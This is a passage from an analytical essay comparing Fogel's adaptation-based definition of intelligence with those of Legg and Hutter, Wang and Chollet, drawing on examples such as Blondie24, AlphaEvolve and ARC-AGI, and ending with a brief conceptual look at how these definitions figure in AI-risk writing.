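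His forecast was wrong, and the results also weaken his case for training programs by evolution. He told Flyover Labs that when a network has thousands or millions of weights, training methods that follow the slope of the error may get stuck on a mediocre solution, and that evolution or some other random search might do much better. DeepMind used a slope-following method on a network with millions of weights and produced the strongest Go player in the world. TD-Gammon, an IBM program that learned backgammon in a similar way in the early 1990s, had already come close to the best human players after 1.5 million games against itself.

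Chellapilla and Fogel suspected that calling any single move correct or incorrect might be meaningless, because the result depends on how all the moves interact. But AlphaGo Zero's training labeled every position in a game with the final result, including good positions from which the player went on to lose. These labels are crude, but their errors tend to average out over millions of games. Newell was wrong to think that wins and losses contain too little information, as Blondie24 had already suggested. Labeling each position, however, seems to have used that information more efficiently than adding up points over several games. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since DeepMind had vastly more computing power than the one PC used for Blondie24.

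None of this counts against Fogel's definition, which doesn't mention evolution. He accepted that individuals, societies and lineages all learn, and in the interview he said that engineers could use evolution and neural networks together or choose whichever suited the problem. He also said that an engineer with a practical problem should start from everything people already know about it. He valued learning from scratch for problems where nobody knows what to do.

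### Language models

Language models are harder to judge by Fogel's definition, and the analysis here is an inference from that definition, not a report of his opinion of them. Developers train them on large amounts of human text, so most of their knowledge comes from people. Training changes the weights in response to errors, which is a form of learning, but developers usually keep the weights fixed once people are using the model. If only the weights mattered, a language model in use would no longer be learning, like the finished Blondie24.

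Given the same position and search depth, Blondie24 makes the same move whatever happened in its earlier games, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently after a user has corrected it, because its input includes the whole conversation so far. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that GPT-3 often did a task better after seeing worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

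If Fogel asks for a store of knowledge and a way of revising it, the conversation can be the store and the model can revise it. One could object that this isn't adaptation because a fixed rule turns the whole conversation into a reply. But the code that bred Blondie24 was also fixed. Its population of networks changed, and Fogel counted the whole arrangement as a system that learns. It seems inconsistent to accept that system and reject this one. The model loses the adaptation when the conversation ends unless something saves it, but Fogel set no minimum duration.

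A better objection is that the model may not be learning anything new. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned a task from the examples or recognized one from its training. Recognition would be closer to the behavior of the wasp, which follows a ready-made routine. Researchers can find out by giving models tasks unlike anything in their training, and the answer may well vary from task to task. By Fogel's definition, a language model in conversation probably has some intelligence, but only testing can establish the range of environments in which it does.

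AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, combines a language model with evolutionary search, Fogel's method. A user supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it. The system keeps a population of programs, prompts a language model to change some of the better ones, then scores the new versions and keeps the promising ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed by the best general method known before it, which dates from 1969.

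Blondie24's mutations were random, while AlphaEvolve's come from a model trained on a great deal of human-written code. AlphaEvolve still benefits from evolutionary search. When DeepMind's researchers removed it and had the model work from the original program each time, the results got worse. As with Blondie24, the clearest candidate for intelligence is the whole loop, which gets better at its goal while the model's weights stay the same. But the loop works as well as it does because it starts with human knowledge, which Fogel tried to do without in his best-known experiment.

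The matrix result bears on Chellapilla and Fogel's claim that programs built to capture human expertise are mostly limited to problems that are "in large part, already solved". The schoolbook way of multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight, and using it at two levels multiplies four-by-four matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found the first general method for complex numbers that needs fewer than 49.

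The gain is small, about 2 percent of the multiplications, and people already had a good method, so this isn't a clean counterexample. But they didn't know the better method. A system that gets most of its knowledge from human writing can therefore go beyond what any human knows, at least where it can test its proposals automatically.

Fogel could fairly say that he was criticizing programs whose builders write the rules, and that a language model learns its weights. This reply would save his claim about expert systems, but he would have to give up the suggestion that human knowledge is itself the obstacle, because the language model in AlphaEvolve had far more of it than MYCIN or Deep Blue did.

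## How the definition compares with Legg and Hutter's

Fogel's definition closely resembles a better-known one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy definitions, including 18 from AI researchers, one of which is Fogel's. Legg and Hutter found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it has to do with success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into their own definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

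Like Fogel's definition, Legg and Hutter's includes goals and a range of environments, but it omits the word "adapt". Legg and Hutter explain that the ability to learn and adapt is implicit, because an agent needs it to succeed in many environments. Most of the differences between the two definitions depend on whether that is true.

Legg and Hutter don't seem to have taken their definition from Fogel. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they build it from ten definitions of human intelligence, nearly all by psychologists. They quote Fogel later, as one of five writers on machine intelligence whose views are clearly connected to theirs, and single out the view of another of the five, the engineer James Albus, as especially close.

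### The formula

*Universal Intelligence* turns the sentence into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns sending each other signals. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards because nobody can explain a goal in words to a dog, or to most machines, but an experimenter can pay either of them for doing the right thing. The agent's universal intelligence is then

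Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent and Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is its score. E is the set of all environments, including those that involve chance, that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's total reward in environment μ, averaged over chance outcomes. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth.

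The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next, but a person who answered 58 on an intelligence test would be marked wrong. Under the formula, an agent that expects simple patterns does better on average, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

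Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. K also depends a little on the programming language, so changing the language may reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter accept both points. They present the formula as a definition and leave the design of a practical test for later.

### Is adaptation implicit?

A small example shows what they mean. Suppose the formula includes only two environments, each with a weight of one half and lasting ten rounds. In the first, going left gives a reward of 0.1 and going right gives none. In the second, only going right gives a reward. The agent starts without knowing which environment it is in.

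An agent that always goes left gets a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, so it scores 0.5. Another agent tries left and switches to right if left brings no reward. It gets 1 and 0.9, for a score of 0.95, because it loses only one round in the second environment before switching. An agent that needed five unrewarded rounds before it switched would score 0.75. The formula therefore favors agents that learn from few trials, while Fogel's definition doesn't.

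But success doesn't always require learning. If a lamp shines green in the first environment and red in the second before the first round, an agent with a built-in reflex, left for green and right for red, earns 1 in both and beats the agent that learns. Fogel would say that only the learner has any intelligence, while the reflex agent scores higher on Legg and Hutter's measure.

Their full set of environments removes much of this disagreement. It also contains a pair of environments, about as simple as the first, in which the colors mean the opposite and the reflex gets no reward. No fixed reflex can suit both pairs, so an agent must find out what the colors mean to do well in all four. Legg and Hutter are therefore right that adaptation is implicit in success across all computable environments, but an agent could succeed without it across a wide range of environments, which is what their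 verbal definition describes and all that any real machine will face.

### Deep Blue's score

Legg and Hutter judge Deep Blue almost as Fogel did, and for similar reasons. They write that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people had done a good deal of work on it. In the formula, Deep Blue's expected reward is very high in chess. But chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments, so its total is very low.

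Legg and Hutter even rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten the program takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but in many environments it would pick up simple regularities that Deep Blue would miss.

Fogel would have agreed with this ranking, but for a different reason. Deep Blue scores low because it can do only one thing, not because it has stopped learning. The imaginary machine that plays fifty games but never improves would score slightly higher with each game its builders added, and a graded score seems to suit it better than a yes or no. Fogel's question is still easier to answer in practice, because an observer can change the rules and watch what happens. Legg and Hutter's ranking of Deep Blue rests on argument,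 since nobody has calculated its score.

Legg and Hutter come closer to Fogel's definition in their discussion of whether a child is as intelligent as an adult than in their formula. They say that the ability to handle a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, and that intelligence seems to be the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. Their formula doesn't separate experience from the ability to learn. An agent gets the same credit for a reward whether it worked out how to earn it or its builders told it how.

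Legg and Hutter also disagree with Fogel about what can be intelligent. He included species and societies, while the first of their three shared features is that intelligence belongs to an individual. They argue against measuring intelligence by survival or number of offspring, because bacteria might then be the most intelligent life on earth. Fogel counted survival as a goal, so he would presumably have accepted that a line of bacteria is intelligent, but he wouldn't have had to call it the most intelligent, because his definition doesn't rank anything.

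### The calculator and the pebble

In *Evolutionary Computation*, Fogel argues against definitions of intelligence based on success, objecting to one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell had called a system intelligent if it achieves the highest expected utility possible for any system with the same computational limits, where utility measures how good the results are. Fogel replied that a calculator would qualify, since no answer to two plus two has a higher utility than four. A pebble at the bottom of a pond might also qualify, since it can't compute anything and nothing else without the power to compute could do better.

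This objection works against Russell's wording because the wording doesn't say how many tasks a system must perform, so the calculator qualifies, and because it judges each system against its own limits, so the pebble qualifies too. Legg and Hutter's definition has neither feature. A calculator scores almost nothing outside arithmetic, and they make no allowance for a system's limits because they think a clause about limited resources is either superfluous or wrong. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, people wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller.

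The pebble still gets a score. In the example with two environments, the agent most like a pebble is the one that always goes left, and it scored 0.5 out of a possible 1. An agent that chose at random would also average 0.5. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, so even a random agent scores above zero. The natural remedy is to subtract a random agent's score from each agent's score. The agent that always goes left would then score zero, and Deep Blue would presumably score a little above zero. With this adjustment, Fogel's objection does little to weaken Legg and Hutter's definition.

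### Where the system ends

The learner in the example creates a difficulty for Fogel because it follows one rule that never changes, which is to go left unless going left has failed to produce a reward. Legg and Hutter describe every agent as a function that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and gives the probability of each possible next action. Even the best possible learner is a fixed system under this description.

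A programmer could also describe the same learner by counting its memory as part of the rule and only the latest reward as the input. Then the rule does change, as soon as choosing left brings no reward. The machine is the same either way, so Fogel needs a reason to prefer this description.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has spent decades on a definition close to Fogel's. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he writes that a computer's behavior over its whole life may follow entirely from its initial state and its experience. It may still solve the same problem differently at different times, depending on what has happened to it in between. Wang therefore looks at single problems instead of whole lives, and asks whether the system's answers change in ways that better achieve its goals.

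The second half of that test is necessary. Many thermostats turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so whether the heating is on at 20 degrees depends on whether the temperature has been rising or falling. The response to 20 degrees depends on the past, but the thermostat never gets better at keeping the room comfortable. The agent that switches to right does get better at earning rewards because of what happened to it. This seems to be the distinction Fogel wanted, and an observer can apply it without deciding which parts of a machine are rule and which are memory.

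The observer still has to decide what counts as the system. Deep Blue fails Wang's test, but Deep Blue together with its engineers passes it. Legg and Hutter also have to say where the agent stops and the environment begins, and they would have to score Deep Blue higher if they counted its engineers as part of the agent. Moving the boundary changes a score under their definition, whereas under Fogel's it can change whether the system counts as intelligent at all. His verdicts therefore mean little unless he names the system each time, as he did with the wasp and her species.

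### Wang's and Chollet's definitions

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He means that an intelligent system has to act before it knows everything relevant and before it has time to consider every possibility. He points out that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every option in turn, even when this works perfectly.

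Wang and Fogel both base their definitions on adaptation, but Wang's is narrower. In his online book he reserves "intelligence" for changes that experience causes within an individual. He classes evolution as another form of adaptation, because the variations it works on don't depend on experience. By Wang's definition, Fogel's wasp species would adapt without being intelligent. Fogel is closer to Legg and Hutter on resources, since neither definition mentions them. The perfect agent in *Universal Intelligence*, AIXI, considers every possible future in every environment that fits its experience so far. No computer could run it, and Wang's definition excludes the unlimited computing power it relies on.

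Wang (2022) distinguishes intelligence from skill in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*. He writes S(t) for how well a system solves problems at time t, and identifies intelligence with the rate at which S(t) rises. If one program solves 90 test problems out of 100 this year and 90 next year, and another goes from 10 to 40, the second is less skilled but more intelligent by this definition. Wang notes that the original IQ worked in roughly this way, because psychologists divided a child's mental age by its actual age. Skill is a fair guide to the ability to learn among people, who start from much the same point, but not among computers, because a programmer can build in any amount of skill at the start.

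Blondie24's S(t) rose during its training and then stayed level. Wang considers this the usual pattern in machine learning and distinguishes it from real adaptation, which doesn't end.

But a rate of improvement can be misleading. A program that already solves 99 problems out of 100 can gain only one more, however well it learns, and beginners at chess usually improve faster than masters without being more intelligent. A measure of learning has to account for what a system already knew and how hard the next step was.

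François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, tried to do this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from those it has already encountered. He argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill by giving a system enough prior knowledge or training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Fogel made the same complaint about built-in expertise, but Chollet also counts how much experience a system needs to learn. The program that bred Blondie24 needed far more games than a human expert plays in a lifetime. This doesn't affect whether the program was intelligent by Fogel's definition, but it means the program had very little intelligence by Chollet's.

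Chollet also published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.7 percent of a held-back set, and 87.5 percent when it used about 172 times as much computation. A harder version followed in March 2025. The leading models solved less than 5 percent of it at first, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 percent in February 2026.

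These scores are evidence that models can apply rules they have not seen in exactly that form, which is close to what Fogel asked of a chess program when he let the king move two squares. They are weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's own sense, because OpenAI had trained o3 on much of the public practice set, and a score doesn't show how much experience the model needed to reach it. Wang agrees with much of Chollet's definition but finds the puzzles too specific, because they rely entirely on vision. A third version of ARC-AGI puts the solver into small video games without instructions, so it has to discover both the rules and the goal by playing. This tests adaptation more directly than any puzzle with worked examples.

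### The definitions in discussions of AI risk

Writers on the dangers of AI have mostly followed Legg and Hutter in defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon quote their definition and call what it describes "optimization power". They then divide this power by the resources an agent uses, because if two agents are equally effective, the one that uses fewer resources seems to them more intelligent. Legg and Hutter meant their example of the rat to rule out this step.

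The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes intelligence to be roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or finding means to an end. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Russell, whose earlier definition Fogel had criticized, makes a similar distinction in *Human Compatible* (2019). He calls machines intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their own objectives, and beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve ours. A machine could therefore become more intelligent while becoming less beneficial.

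In Legg and Hutter's formula, the rewards come from the environment, and no term reflects whether they are given for something good. An agent that earns its rewards by curing a disease can have the same score as one that earns them by spreading it.

This separation of ability from goals is a matter of definition, so it isn't evidence that capable machines will have bad goals, or even that ability and goals vary independently in the machines people build. Someone who reserved the word "intelligent" for systems that also have sensible goals would need another word for being very good at achieving one's goals, whatever they are, and the worry about bad goals would apply to the systems that word described.

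Wang is more skeptical about superintelligence and argues that whether the idea makes sense depends on how intelligence is defined. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, he accepts that machines may well overtake people, since their set keeps growing while the human one stays about the same. If it consists of general principles of thought, he expects people to understand those principles by the time they can build a machine that follows them, so the machine should remain comprehensible. This second argument is doubtful, because Deep Blue's designers understood its principles completely and still couldn't have predicted its moves without running it, or beaten it at chess.

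Like Legg and Hutter's definition, Fogel's does not require goals to be good. He called the wasp species intelligent although its goals are very bad for crickets. His definition would be less useful than theirs for judging danger, because a system that cannot adapt can still do great harm if its builders have given it enough skill. But it highlights adaptation, which matters for control because people can often defeat a brittle machine by changing its circumstances, while an adaptive one may adjust. This is an inference from the definition, not a warning from Fogel. In his 2016 interview with Flyover Labs, he did not discuss intelligent machines as a danger. The closest he came was saying that he wanted to see self-driving cars tested in reality and not only in simulation.
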